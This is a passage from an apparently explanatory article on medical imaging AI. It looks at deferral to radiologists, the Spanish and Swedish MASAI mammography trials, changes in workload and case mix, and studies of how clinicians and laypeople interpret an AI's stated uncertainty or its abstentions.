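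Thresholds may not carry over either, even within a country. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed from the stored ones.

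Both deferral studies used decisions that radiologists had already made. Their results show how many errors a new division of labour would have produced if the radiologists had read exactly as before, but not whether radiologists would read differently under it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the Dutch team's next step is a prospective study of 84,000 women.

### Trials with patients

Two trials tested related systems in working screening programmes, but both sorted exams by the risk of cancer rather than by the network's uncertainty. Risk and uncertainty can differ, because a network may rate an unfamiliar image as low risk.

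The first was a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, which Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) summarises. Each exam went through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the AI cleared exams it classed as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The second procedure cut reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also led to 14.8% more women being recalled, too many to pass the trial's test for being no worse than ordinary reading. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography, while detection and recall rates stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

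The second trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI never cleared anyone without a radiologist. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* explains that the AI flagged high-risk images for closer attention, and that one radiologist, instead of two, could read low-risk images. HealthDay's *AI assisted mammograms catch more hard to detect breast cancers* reports that this reduced workload by 44%.

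MASAI also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between a clear result and the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial is evidence that AI-supported reading was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

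MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a machine can safely redistribute radiologists' work. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial is not evidence for letting the machine decide alone when it is certain.

### Do people get only the hardest cases?

Deferral might leave doctors with only difficult cases. They might tire, make more errors and lose their sense of what a normal image looks like. Deferral could also save less work than it appears to, since removing the easiest 38% of exams doesn't remove 38% of the work if the remaining exams take longer to read. Verboom says that researchers still need to measure the effect on reading time.

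Deferral can work because a case that is hard for a network is not necessarily hard for a radiologist. In the Dutch data, cancer was no more common in the deferred exams than in the others, with RSNA giving rates of 8.6 per 1,000 exams when the network was uncertain and 9.8 when it was certain. However, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, and dense tissue can hide tumours from radiologists too. The radiologists had originally read these exams mixed in with all the others, so the study can't show how well they would read many deferred exams in a row.

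Sorting by risk changes the mix of exams much more. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists in the Spanish trial's AI procedure read about a third of the exams. If they found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, roughly one in 50 of the exams they read led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 160 under ordinary reading. Radiologists who expect more cancers may recall more women, and recalls did rise. But these radiologists also had AI support, so the trial can't separate the effect of the mix from that of the advice. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, for a related analysis, the MASAI researchers plan to run their AI on the control group's exams and compare how radiologists did with and without it on low-risk and high-risk images.

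A hospital could reduce the problem by adding a random sample of the cases the system handled confidently to the doctors' list, without marking them. This would use up some of the time the system saved, but doctors would keep seeing ordinary images and could catch some of the system's confident errors.

### How people read stated uncertainty

A person has to interpret whatever the machine outputs. In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own probabilities, for example by expressing uncertainty, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at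 telling right answers from wrong ones.

That improvement in judging answers may not improve how patients are treated. A doctor may read the stated uncertainty correctly and still choose the same treatment, sometimes rightly, as with Mrs Green. People may also reject a machine's correct answer. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes a simulated review in which specialists who settled disagreements between readers occasionally overruled the AI on cancers it had found.

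The obvious alternative is to hide unreliable predictions. This assumes that doctors who learn that the system has abstained will decide as they would have without it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2025 user study in which more than 200 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients and chose treatments for them. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and hiding those predictions restored most of the lost accuracy.

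But the clinicians' errors changed. When they saw a message that the system had abstained, they missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. Including the reason in the message, such as "urea not measured" or "few similar patients in the data", might prevent this misreading, but a hospital would have to test that with its own clinicians.
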